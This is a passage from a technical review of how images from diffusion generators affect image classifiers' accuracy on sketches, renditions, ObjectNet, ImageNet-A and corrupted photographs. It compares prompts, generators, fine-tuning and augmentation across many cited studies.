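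The "rendition" template scored 1.6 points higher than the "photo" template on ObjectNet, which is odd because ObjectNet consists of photographs. On such a small test, the difference is about 34 photographs, too few to justify an explanation.

Bansal and Grover attribute the uneven gains to how closely the generated images resemble each test set. They measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features in a neural network:

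FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

Lower values mean more similar sets. Averaged over the 1,000 classes, the distances were:

| Training images | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 248 | 225 | 179 | 224 |
| Generated from 80 templates | 210 | 190 | 223 | 255 |

By FID, the generated images are closer than the real ones to sketches and renditions, and further from both sets of photographs. FID is unreliable for small samples, and ImageNet-Sketch has only about 50 images per class, so the comparison within each column means more than the exact values. The pattern matches the full ImageNet-1K experiment, which found large gains on sketches and renditions but little or no gain elsewhere.

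Bansal and Grover also tried giving the generator the CLIP features of a training photograph instead of a text prompt. Accuracy rose to only 32.2% on sketches and stayed at 50.0% on renditions. The students who checked the images found the intended class in 54% of them, so wrong labels may explain the low accuracy. When the generator received a text prompt as well and started from a heavily noised photograph, the scores were 46.7% on sketches, 71.4% on renditions and 47.9% on ObjectNet, almost the same as with the templates alone.

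Yu and colleagues compared prompts on all 1,000 ImageNet classes by training a ResNet-50 on real photographs plus 1.2 to 6 million generated images, made either with "a photo of a {class}" or with their more varied prompts from GPT-3.5. The varied prompts gave higher accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, and the advantage grew with the number of images. Half of the varied images imitate art styles, which could explain the gain on ImageNet-Sketch but probably not the one on ImageNet-V2. More varied surroundings may have helped on ImageNet-V2, as may better labels. The plain prompt doesn't specify which meaning of an ambiguous class name is intended, such as the bird or the machine for "crane". For the varied prompts, Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list the possible meanings of each class name and added the one that best matched the real photographs.

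### A generator trained only on ImageNet

Stable Diffusion was trained on a web collection full of drawings, toys and paintings. To test the effect of generated images without that training data, Bansal and Grover used a generator trained only on ImageNet-1K. Like Stable Diffusion, it is a latent diffusion model, but it takes a class label instead of text. In this comparison, adding its images to the real ones raised accuracy from 49.8% to 55.0% on renditions and from 42.3% to 46.1% on ObjectNet. Accuracy on sketches fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.9%.

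Combining this with the prompt experiment builds up the full gain in steps. Each row below gives the change in percentage points from the row before.

| Added images | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the ImageNet-only generator | −0.5 | +5.2 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| From Stable Diffusion, "a photo of a {class}" | +7.8 | +4.5 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| From Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | +12.7 | +11.7 | +0.4 | +2.6 |
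| Total | +20.0 | +21.4 | +1.2 | +5.2 |

Doubling the dataset with images from the ImageNet-only generator did not improve accuracy on sketches, so longer training is a poor explanation for the 20-point gain there. Nearly two thirds of that gain came with the change from one prompt template to 80. On ObjectNet, by contrast, the ImageNet-only generator achieved 3.8 of the 5.2 points gained, and replacing it with Stable Diffusion prompted for photographs brought no further improvement. In this small experiment, most of the ObjectNet gain therefore did not require knowledge from the web.

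The two generators in the middle step differ in size, image resolution and how they receive the class, as well as in training data. The ImageNet-only generator also learned from all 1,000 classes, while the classifier had photographs of only 100, so some of the improvement on renditions and ObjectNet could come from the other 900 classes.

### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on ImageNet

A tighter control keeps the same generator but makes its output more like ImageNet. Bansal and Grover fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 (trained it further) on the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and their labels for one pass through the data, then generated a new training set of the same size. The classifier was a ResNeXt-50, this time with all 1,000 classes.

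| Training images | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4% | 25.0% | 42.2% | 68.5% | 40.6% |
| Generated, original model | 32.4% | 21.6% | 37.4% | 26.2% | 19.4% |
| Generated, fine-tuned model | 38.1% | 9.4% | 18.4% | 28.0% | 16.7% |
| Real and generated, original model | 78.4% | 40.1% | 56.2% | 66.5% | 39.4% |
| Real and generated, fine-tuned model | 78.0% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 66.0% | 37.5% |

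(The paper's running text gives the 28.2% as 56.2%, evidently a misprint.)

Fine-tuning the generator cut the gain from mixed training on sketches from 15.1 points to 3.2 and removed the gain on renditions. Both mixed sets have 2.6 million images, so size cannot explain the difference. When used alone, the fine-tuned generator's images were better training data for ordinary photographs, so fine-tuning did not simply make the generator worse. The most likely explanation is that it made the generated images more like the ImageNet photographs already in the training set.

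The prompts remain a possible confound. Bansal and Grover describe both generated sets as conditioned on class labels, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned model received the same 80 templates. If it received plain class names, the prompts account for part of the loss. *Real-Fake*, which also adapted Stable Diffusion to ImageNet, reported gains of only about one point on sketches and renditions, so this experiment is not the only evidence for the basic finding.

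Classifiers trained on a mix of real photographs and the fine-tuned model's images scored 3.1 points lower on ObjectNet than those trained on real photographs alone, whereas mixing in images from the ImageNet-only generator had raised the score by 3.8 points. The 100-class experiment has fewer training photographs and a less reliable ObjectNet score, and either could explain the difference.

Yu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning also limits how many generated images are useful. In earlier work, images from an Imagen model fine-tuned on ImageNet raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.7% to 78.2%, but the classifier did worse than with photographs alone when trained on more than 4.8 million of them. Yu and colleagues reached 79.3% with a generator they had not fine-tuned, and saw no such decline with up to 12 million images. They attribute the decline to a lack of variety in the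 fine-tuned model's images. However, they had no access to that model and judged its variety from the images in the earlier paper. Their own method also uses a different generator, separate normalization layers and balanced batches, any of which could have prevented the decline.

### Thirteen generators from 2022 to 2025

Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared 13 generators, keeping almost everything else fixed. The scores below are for classifiers trained on 500 images per class, generated from class-name prompts with a guidance scale of 2. Training on the same number of real photographs gave 73.0%.

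| Year | Accuracy on real photographs after training on each generator's images |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 45.5% |
| 2023 | Stable Diffusion 2.1: 30.5%; SDXL: 30.5%; SDXL-Turbo: 10.3% |
| 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3.0: 39.4%; 3.5 Medium: 38.9%; 3.5 Large: 28.2%; 3.5 Large Turbo: 15.0%; Sana: 22.1%; Flux-dev: 19.3%; Flux-schnell: 16.1% |
| 2025 | Lumina 2.0: 24.7%; Qwen-Image: 9.9% |

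The oldest generator ranked first and one of the newest ranked last, but accuracy did not decline steadily between them. SDXL-Turbo, 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux-schnell are distilled models that need only four denoising steps instead of 50. Without these three, average accuracy by release year was 45.5% for 2022, 30.5% for 2023, 29.6% for 2024 and 17.3% for 2025. There is only one generator from 2022 and two from 2025, and accuracy varies by 20 points among the 2024 models, so release date is a weak guide to a particular generator's accuracy.

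Fast distilled models allow a closer comparison because each has a slower counterpart in the same family. Accuracy was 20.2 points lower for SDXL-Turbo than for SDXL, 13.2 points lower for 3.5 Large Turbo than for 3.5 Large, and 3.2 points lower for Flux-schnell than for Flux-dev.

Some of the low scores may come from generating images at an unsuitable size. Adamkiewicz and colleagues generated 512-pixel images with every model except SDXL. Li and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained mainly on 768-pixel images, produces many failures at 512. When they added its images to the real ones in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy was 59.9% with 512-pixel images and 66.9% with 768-pixel images. In the 13-generator experiment, the classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 images scored 51.6% on new images from that generator. The next-lowest score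 for a classifier on its own generator's images was 77.6%, so many of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 training images may have been malformed.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute the overall decline mainly to a loss of variety. Besides coverage, they measured density, which counts how many generated images fall in the neighbourhoods of real ones. Many of the worst training sets combined low coverage with high density. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were low on both, which suggests that their images had moved away from real photographs altogether. Generators that scored better on standard prompt-following tests tended to produce worse training data from class names. One possible reason is that a model tuned to follow prompts closely turns a one-word prompt into a standard picture of a sharp, central object against a blurred or plain background.

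Loss of fine texture in the autoencoder, by contrast, does not explain why newer generators do worse. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated their autoencoder test with SDXL and Flux, accuracy on fine detail alone was 37.1% and 37.7%, nearly the same as the 37.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Object detection showed a similar decline. Average precision was 20.2 after training on real photographs, 11.9 after training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 3.1 after training on Qwen-Image images. Segmentation followed the same general trend. But all the test images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no sketches, renditions or ObjectNet images, and the ranking might change on ImageNet-R. For example, SDXL tends to produce art-like pictures when the prompt is short, which could lower accuracy on photographs and raise it on renditions.

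Smaller comparisons also favour the older model. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained classifiers on 130,000 generated images of the ImageNet-100 classes and tested them on real photographs. The classifiers scored 59.1% with training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 59.2% with version 1.5, 55.9% with version 2.1 and 52.8% with SDXL.

When real photographs are part of the training set, the choice of generator can matter much less. Li and colleagues generated variations of real photographs by adding noise to them and using the model to remove it. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 66.2% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 66.9% with 2.1 and 66.2% with 3.5, each at its best image size. The choice mattered more for birds. With five photographs per species and a generator fine-tuned on them, accuracy was 60.4% for version 1.5, 48.7% for 2.1 and 44.7% for 3.5. Training without generated images gave 52.2%, so images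 from the two newer models lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues noticed that these images looked better but often had the wrong beak or feather colours. They fine-tuned all three models with the same procedure, which may suit version 1.5 best.

The 13-generator experiment showed, using captions, that a newer generator can make better training data if it receives more than a class name. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) replaces text with image features from DINOv2 or DINOv3, encoders trained on very large collections of unlabelled images. On ImageNet-100, classifiers trained on three times as many generated images as there are real ones beat the 77.3% scored by the model trained on real images. Classifiers trained on images from a generator that received only class labels reached at most 68.5%. These are again scores on ordinary photographs,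 and part of the improvement presumably comes from what the encoders had already learned.

### Naming the target style in the prompt

An experimenter who knows the style of the test images can name it in the prompt. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022) did this by turning each training image into versions that matched the other styles in a dataset. Li and colleagues tested the idea on DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles. They started with 20 photographs per class and generated more images with prompts of the form "a {style} image of a {class}". Their strongest method overall, Diff-Mix, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the photographs, then edits a photograph of one class using a prompt for another, so that an object of the second class appears against the original background.

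| Test images | Real photographs only | With Diff-Mix images | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 24.5% | 49.7% | 3.0 |
| Sketches | 2.3% | 24.9% | 14.2 |
| Clip art | 6.4% | 31.6% | 6.7 |
| Paintings | 6.0% | 24.7% | 5.1 |
| Infographics | 1.6% | 11.0% | 7.7 |
| Quick line drawings | 0.8% | 5.0% | 6.7 |

Accuracy on quick line drawings rose by only 4.2 points, compared with 22.6 on sketches. Li and colleagues suggest that these drawings, made of a few simple strokes, are too unlike anything Stable Diffusion produces. However, the last column compares the odds p/(1−p) before and after, and by that measure quick drawings improved as much as clip art. This ratio is uncertain because the starting accuracy of 0.8% is close to the 0.3% expected from guessing. By either measure, the final accuracy of 5% is too low to be of practical use.

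The experiment did not test prompts that leave out the style. Accuracy on photographs doubled, so accuracy on the other styles would probably have risen even without naming the style. But the odds of a correct classification increased more for every other style than for photographs, which is consistent with a separate benefit from naming the style.

Diff-Mix also shows that a generator fine-tuned on photographs can still produce drawings. Li and colleagues trained a small number of added weights for 1,000 steps and named each style in the prompt. Bansal and Grover fine-tuned on 1.3 million photographs, and their loss on renditions may depend on how far they trained the generator and what they prompted it to produce.

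### Prompting for hard photographs

The same approach could in principle produce unusual photographs for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Of the 80 CLIP templates, two describe a "hard to see" object and a few others describe a dark or cropped photo, but none specifies a viewpoint, a rotation or a room. The small ObjectNet gains from mixed training are therefore weak evidence of how much prompts written to produce unusual photographs would help.

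Viewpoint is difficult to control with text. *Farm3D* (2023), which needed pictures of animals from all sides, found that Stable Diffusion mostly produced front and side views. Adding "side", "front" or "back" to the prompt did not work well, but describing the animal as "walking away from the camera" did. *Realiz3D* (2026) prompts its text-to-image model for front, back, left and right views and reports that the output often does not match the prompt, although using the four prompts still increases the variety of poses.

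Backgrounds are easier to vary. In the ImageNet-100 experiment by Sariyildiz and colleagues, adding a parent category and a random scene to the class name raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 13.7% to 21.9%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at about 63%. A generally better classifier would have improved on both, so this is the most direct sign that prompts can help with hard photographs in particular. However, the parent category and the scene were added together, so the scene may not explain the whole gain. Fan and colleagues also got higher ImageNet-A scores from captions of real photographs than from the 80 templates.

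Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Objects*, vary background and pose systematically. With only five photographs of each aircraft model, one model might appear only on runways and another only in the air, and a classifier could learn the setting instead of the aircraft. They use a captioning model to describe the background and pose in every photograph, and fine-tune the generator with those descriptions in its prompts. They then generate each class with background and pose pairs drawn from the whole dataset. If X is the image, Y the class and Z the background and pose, ordinary generation reproduces

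P(X | Y) = Σ_Z P(X | Y, Z) · P(Z | Y),

where the setting depends on the class. Their method aims for

P(X | do(Y)) = Σ_Z P(X | Y, Z) · P(Z),

where "do" means choosing the class without letting it influence the setting. On aircraft, a CLIP classifier reached 57.4% with these images, compared with 50.0% for DataDream, an earlier fine-tuning method, and 44.4% for real photographs alone. On pets, where the starting accuracy was already 92.8%, it gained nothing. The test photographs came from the same datasets as the training ones, so the benefit for unfamiliar settings is still untested. Yu and colleagues also asked for varied objects, lighting and camera angles, but their shifted test sets were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which offer little opportunity to see the effect.

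Another option is to use a classifier to measure difficulty. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues steer generation towards images the classifier is uncertain about. With the same number of ImageNet-100 training images, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 61.6% without steering, 68.0% at the best setting and 66.9% with stronger steering. *Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model for Synthesizing Effective Training Data* (2024) instead trains the generator to accept a difficulty score along with the class. Given a high score and no text prompt, the generator produced some images that no longer showed the intended class. An image can be hard to classify because the object is in an unusual pose or because it is missing. Unclear photographs were removed from ImageNet-A by hand, but neither of these methods includes a manual check of the generated images.

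## Corruption tests on models trained with generated images

Models trained only on generated images do worst on corrupted photographs. In Bansal and Grover's severity-5 test, such models reached 3.3% accuracy, compared with 20.5% for models trained on real images and 21.75% for models trained on both. That test covered only convolutional networks and one set of generated images. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range by testing models that other groups had already trained on generated images, alongside similar models trained on real images.

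Two of these models are ordinary classifiers, the 1,000-class ResNet-50 from Sariyildiz and colleagues and a ViT-B that Fan and colleagues trained on images generated from class-name prompts. The text gives the ViT-B's training set as about one million images, but its accuracy matches that of the version trained on 16 million.

The third model, SynCLR, is self-supervised, which means that its encoder learned without class labels. As *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) explains, a language model wrote 150 million captions and a text-to-image model made four pictures from each. Training then brings together the features of pictures that share a caption. If a is the feature vector of one picture and b₁, …, b_K are those of the candidates, the model's probability that candidate i shares its caption is

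q_i = exp(a·b_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(a·b_j/τ),

where τ controls how sharply the model favours the closest match. Training raises q_i for the true matches. The encoder has no final layer for naming classes, so Singh and colleagues trained one on the real ImageNet photographs.

The fourth model, SynCLIP, is a CLIP model that Fan and colleagues trained on 371 million generated images and their captions. It picks the class name whose text features best match the picture, so it needs no final layer.

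The main score is relative corruption accuracy, R, the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps on corrupted images.

| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 53.0% | 66.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 14.4% | 33.5% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8% | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 25.4% | 49.8% |
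| MoCo v3 (self-supervised) | 1.2 million real | 76.7% | 54.3% | 70.8% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 49.9% | 62.0% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3% | 45.6% | 66.8% |
| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 23.5% | 42.6% |

In every pair, the model trained on generated images kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy on corrupted images. This was true even of SynCLR, which learned from 500 times as many images as MoCo v3. SynCLR is the only one of the four models trained on generated images that has higher clean accuracy than its counterpart. Its final layer, which learned from real photographs, probably helped.

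### Flat and depth-aware corruptions

Singh and colleagues tested only ten types of corruption because they had limited time and computing power. Five come from ImageNet-C: shot noise, motion blur, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression. The other five come from ImageNet-3DCC, which takes distance into account: near focus, far focus, fog and two kinds of motion blur. Results differ greatly between the two groups, which the overall average does not show.

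Low clean accuracy also complicates the comparison. Weak classifiers tend to have lower R, although low clean accuracy could in principle inflate it. Fan and colleagues trained four CLIP models on different numbers of real images, and R on the ImageNet-C corruptions rose from 44% to 52% as clean accuracy rose from 55% to 66%.

To estimate the effect of clean accuracy, we can assume that a corruption divides the odds of a correct answer, p/(1−p), by the same factor for both models in a pair. Plotting corrupted accuracy against clean accuracy on logit scales would then give a line with a slope of 1. The slope for the four CLIP models trained on real images is about 1.06, so the assumption is reasonable at least for them.

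For example, the ImageNet-C corruptions reduce the real-trained ResNet-50's odds from 4.03 to 0.93, a factor of 4.35. The generated-only ResNet-50 starts with odds of 0.75. Dividing those odds by 4.35 gives 0.17, which corresponds to an expected accuracy of 14.7%. The table shows the same calculation for every pair.

| Pair | Corruptions | Real-trained | Trained on generated images | Expected from clean accuracy |
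|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 48.1% | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Depth-aware | 57.8% | 22.3% | 20.3% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-C | 50.0% | 21.6% | 23.9% |
| ViT-B | Depth-aware | 57.1% | 29.1% | 29.5% |
| MoCo v3 and SynCLR | ImageNet-C | 50.4% | 40.4% | 56.1% |
| MoCo v3 and SynCLR | Depth-aware | 58.1% | 59.4% | 63.5% |
| CLIP and SynCLIP | ImageNet-C | 40.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| CLIP and SynCLIP | Depth-aware | 50.6% | 29.7% | 36.9% |

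Low clean accuracy is enough to explain how the generated-only ResNet-50 and ViT-B score on the depth-aware corruptions. SynCLR scores slightly higher than MoCo v3 on these corruptions, though not as high as its clean accuracy would suggest. On ImageNet-C, all four models score below what their clean accuracy predicts, by between 2 points (ViT-B) and 16 points (SynCLR). The conclusion that training on generated images makes models much less robust to corruption is well supported for ImageNet-C, but not for the depth-aware corruptions.

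Noise and compression, which the depth-aware set lacks, do not fully explain the difference between the groups. Both groups include motion blur, and the generated-only ResNet-50 scores 5.6% on the ImageNet-C version and 16.8% on the harder of the two depth-aware versions. The real-trained ResNet-50 scores 47.6% and 50.4% on the same tests, so they are about equally difficult for it.

One possible cause is the way the test images were saved. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even a blurred picture has some compression damage. This could hurt a model that is unusually sensitive to compression. An easy check would be to save clean validation photographs the same way and test the models on them.

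All ten corruptions are computer-generated, although Singh and colleagues describe them as real-world noise. Some evidence suggests that such tests predict performance under real conditions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between average performance on computer-generated corruptions and on photographs taken in bad conditions. They tested segmentation models, which label every pixel, so the result may not fully apply to classifiers.

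### Whether generated images are too clean

Singh and colleagues suggest that real photographs contain noise, blur and other common corruptions, while generated images do not. If so, training on real photographs would give a classifier some exposure to these corruptions. They did not test this by measuring the corruptions in either kind of training set or by adding them to the generated images.

The first half of the explanation is plausible for models trained on web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a large web collection. But they treat noise and blur as largely absent from the curated ImageNet training set, so the explanation is less convincing for the ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on it. JPEG compression is different because most real photographs are already JPEG files (*Few-Shot Synthetic Image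 Attribution*, 2025).

The generated-only ResNet-50's training included blurred images. Sariyildiz and colleagues used the augmentation recipe of DINO, a self-supervised method, and *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) lists Gaussian blur among its steps. The network still scored only 5.6% on motion blur from ImageNet-C, so a lack of blurred training images cannot fully explain the low score. Training with Gaussian blur may not help much with motion blur, however, because Gaussian blur spreads each point evenly in all directions, while motion blur smears it along a line.

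LAION-C could be used to test the idea further. It has six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web, including mosaics made of other pictures, bent vertical lines and checkerboards of light and dark. If CLIP models trained on real images do better than SynCLIP mainly because their training data included corrupted images, their advantage should shrink on these distortions. The comparison would need to account for clean accuracy, since LAION-C is also much harder than ImageNet-C.

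### A comparison with the same training recipe

Differences in training could account for some of the gaps between the paired models. Singh and colleagues took most of their real-trained models from a public library, and these had been trained with their makers' own recipes. MAE, a self-supervised model trained on real ImageNet photographs, had an R of 51.0%, close to that of the generated-only ViT-B. DINOv2, trained on 142 million real images, reached 83.9%. The difference between these two real-trained models is larger than the gap within any of the four pairs.

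The CLIP models from Fan and colleagues allow a much fairer comparison. At each dataset size, they used the same training settings for real images, generated images and a random mixture of the two. Singh and colleagues tested all three versions on the ImageNet-C corruptions. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by R.

| Training images | Real | Generated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 55%, 44% | 47%, 29% | 56%, 46% |
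| 128 million | 60%, 46% | 51%, 28% | 62%, 48% |
| 256 million | 65%, 51% | 54%, 31% | 65%, 52% |
| 371 million | 66%, 52% | 55%, 31% | 66%, 52% |

With 371 million images, the gap in R between models trained on real and generated images is 21 points. The gap between SynCLIP and the public CLIP model is about 28 points, so differences in training recipe and data probably explain about a quarter of that larger gap.

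Lower clean accuracy explains some of the remaining 21 points. The model trained on 64 million real images has the same 55% clean accuracy as the one trained on 371 million generated images, but its R is 44% rather than 31%, so a 13-point gap remains at equal clean accuracy. The training settings differ slightly, because Fan and colleagues used smaller batches and a higher learning rate for the smaller datasets.

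This is the best evidence that something about the generated images themselves makes models more vulnerable to corruption, but it comes from only five types of corruption and one kind of model. Fan and colleagues had also trained ViT-B classifiers on real photographs, using the same settings as for the ones trained only on generated images. Singh and colleagues did not test the classifiers trained on photographs, which would provide an equally clean comparison for ordinary classifiers.

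### Errors in fine detail

Another possible cause is that generated images have unrealistic fine detail, and a classifier learns to depend on it. In a natural photograph, the strength S of a pattern typically falls with its spatial frequency f, roughly as

S(f) ∝ f^(−α).

High frequencies correspond to fine texture and sharp edges. Adamkiewicz and colleagues note that images from diffusion models depart from this pattern and that convolutional networks are sensitive to high frequencies. Noise, blur and compression all alter high frequencies.

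Researchers who build detectors for generated images agree that these images differ most from real ones in fine detail, but disagree about whether they have too much or too little of it. *AdaptPrompt* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 images have too much energy across a broad range of high frequencies, whereas *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) finds that generated images are usually too smooth. The second paper finds that the pattern varies with the generator and the number of denoising steps, which might explain the disagreement.

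*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) trained classifiers on real photographs with a generator's artifacts added at increasing strengths, a method that can isolate the artifacts' effect. On ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed until the strength reached 0.5 on the paper's scale, but when classifying aircraft models, any amount of artifacts reduced it. These scores are on ordinary test images, so they don't show whether artifacts make a classifier vulnerable to noise or compression. Testing the same classifiers on ImageNet-C would show this.

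Reliance on texture over shape is unlikely to explain why SynCLIP lost more than half of its accuracy to the ten corruptions. Earlier work had linked reliance on shape to better robustness against corruption. Singh and colleagues tested the models on about 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and SynCLIP relied on shape more than any other model. They suggest that the generated images may lack variety in texture, which would push the model towards shape without making it robust to altered textures.

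### Changing the prompts or adding real images

The prompts used to generate training images considerably affect corruption robustness. Singh and colleagues tested the ViT-B models that Fan and colleagues had trained on different sets of generated images. R again covers only the ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Prompts | Clean accuracy, 16 million images | R, 1 million images | R, 16 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
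| Class names | 51% | 39% | 42% |
| Captions of ImageNet photographs | 60% | 37% | 44% |
| 80 CLIP templates | 55% | 44% | 54% |

With 16 million images, R was 12 points higher with the templates than with class names. Multiplying R by clean accuracy gives about 30% accuracy on corrupted images for the templates, 26% for the captions and 21% for the class names, although the captions did best on clean images. By the odds calculation used earlier, a ViT-B trained on real images would score about 27% if its clean accuracy were 55%, so the templates seem to remove the small shortfall seen with class names.

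The content of the templates explains the improvement better than Singh and colleagues' view that more descriptive prompts produce more varied images. The captions are more descriptive than the templates but barely improved results on ImageNet-R. Some templates ask for damaged photographs, and many others ask for renditions with unusual textures. Training on images generated from the 80 templates, minus those that mention damage, would show which group matters more.

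The templates alone are not a reliable remedy. Bansal and Grover also used them to train classifiers only on generated images, and those classifiers still failed at severity 5, though the networks and generation settings were different and the test was much harder.

With 371 million training examples, adding real images to the generated ones raised CLIP's R from 31% to 52%, the same as training on real images alone. At the three smaller sizes, the mixture scored one or two points higher than real images alone. CLIP therefore needed real images for only about half of its training examples to match training on real images alone, but the generated images added little robustness of their own. Increasing the number of generated images from 64 million to 371 million raised R by only two points.

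*Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs* (2023) reports a similar pattern for ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. Models trained only on generated images did worse than those trained on real ones, while training on both improved accuracy under strong noise. The generator was trained on ImageNet, and the mixed sets were larger than the real one, which could explain some of the benefit.

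### Altering generated images during training

If generated images are too clean or have the wrong texture, altering them during training might help. *StableRep* (2023) tried a simple version of this with self-supervised models, shrinking 5% of training images to 64 or 128 pixels and enlarging them again to remove fine detail. Accuracy on the low-resolution images of CIFAR-100 rose from 74.4% to 84.1%, and average accuracy on 11 datasets rose from 82.2% to 83.7%. The change helped models trained on generated images more than those trained on real ones.

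SynCLR's training also shrank some images, but the model scored 7 points lower than MoCo v3 on pixelated images and 12 points lower on JPEG-compressed ones. Shrinking images at this rate is therefore not enough to make the model robust to other losses of detail.

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, went further and replaced the textures of training images with those of paintings. Their method encodes the training image as features c and a painting as features s, and computes

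σ(s) × (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel. A decoder turns the result back into a picture, which keeps the object's shape but takes on the painting's colours and textures. They chose from 1,000 paintings at random, so the same training image could look different each time.

The classifiers were small networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel images from 200 ImageNet classes. Generated images replaced some of the real ones in each pass through the data. The table also includes TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen simple change, such as a rotation or a shift in colour. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images followed by accuracy on corrupted ones.

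| Training method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 77.4%, 48.8% | 62.0%, 24.6% |
| With generated images | 80.3%, 52.0% | 73.4%, 33.7% |
| Real images, TrivialAugment | 81.9%, 65.9% | 68.0%, 39.4% |
| Real images, TrivialAugment and painting styles | 82.1%, 70.1% | 68.1%, 44.4% |
| With generated images, TrivialAugment and painting styles | 82.4%, 71.6% | 73.1%, 48.0% |

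Generated images improved accuracy on corrupted images for both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but TrivialAugment alone improved it more, with almost no extra computation. When training already included TrivialAugment and painting styles, adding generated images raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on TinyImageNet. These scores come from the best of three runs, so the 1.5-point gain is uncertain.

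Siedel and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated TinyImageNet images alone. Accuracy on corrupted images was highest when every training image had the style of a painting. The best of these classifiers was nearly as accurate on clean images as the baseline trained on real images, and more accurate on corrupted ones. Training only on generated images therefore doesn't have to produce poor corruption robustness. However, the baseline's training images had no painting styles, and the generator had learned from ImageNet, which contains far more photographs than TinyImageNet.

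They argue that the paintings replace unrealistic textures while keeping the well-drawn shapes of the generated images. The best CIFAR settings fit this argument, since they applied painting styles to generated images more often than to real ones. But painting styles also greatly improved the classifiers trained only on real images, so varied textures may simply help with any training set.

*SynGallery* (Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues, 2026) placed museum paintings in computer-rendered galleries and trained a model to recognise the same paintings in visitors' photographs. Rendering each painting from several angles helped, but adding blur, sensor noise and compression to the renders consistently reduced accuracy. The visitors' photographs were ordinary phone pictures, not badly corrupted ones, and the renders did not come from a text-to-image model. Still, the result suggests that training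 on corrupted images could improve ImageNet-C scores while lowering accuracy on normal photographs. Testing this on ImageNet would require adding the same noise, blur and compression to both real and generated training images, and reporting clean and corrupted accuracy for each.

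## Studies of what makes ImageNet-A and ObjectNet images hard

Classifiers trained only on generated images recognise fewer of the photographs in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than classifiers trained on real ones do. Generating busier scenes with smaller objects might narrow this gap if the photographs are hard mostly because their objects are small and surrounded by clutter, but it probably would not if the difficulty comes from unusual viewpoints or natural texture. Some of ImageNet-A's difficulty also comes from how its makers chose the photographs.

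### The filter behind ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues used two ResNet-50s to filter ImageNet-A, removing the photographs those models classified correctly. The two models therefore score about zero by construction, which makes their score a misleading baseline. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17%. The ResNet-50 that Sariyildiz and colleagues trained only on generated images scored 3.6%, which is only about 107 more correct photographs out of 7,500.

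Changing the augmentation alone has a larger effect. A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs scored 4.4% with Cutout, which hides part of each image, and 7.3% with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The 3.6% is therefore not evidence that training on generated images makes a classifier robust.

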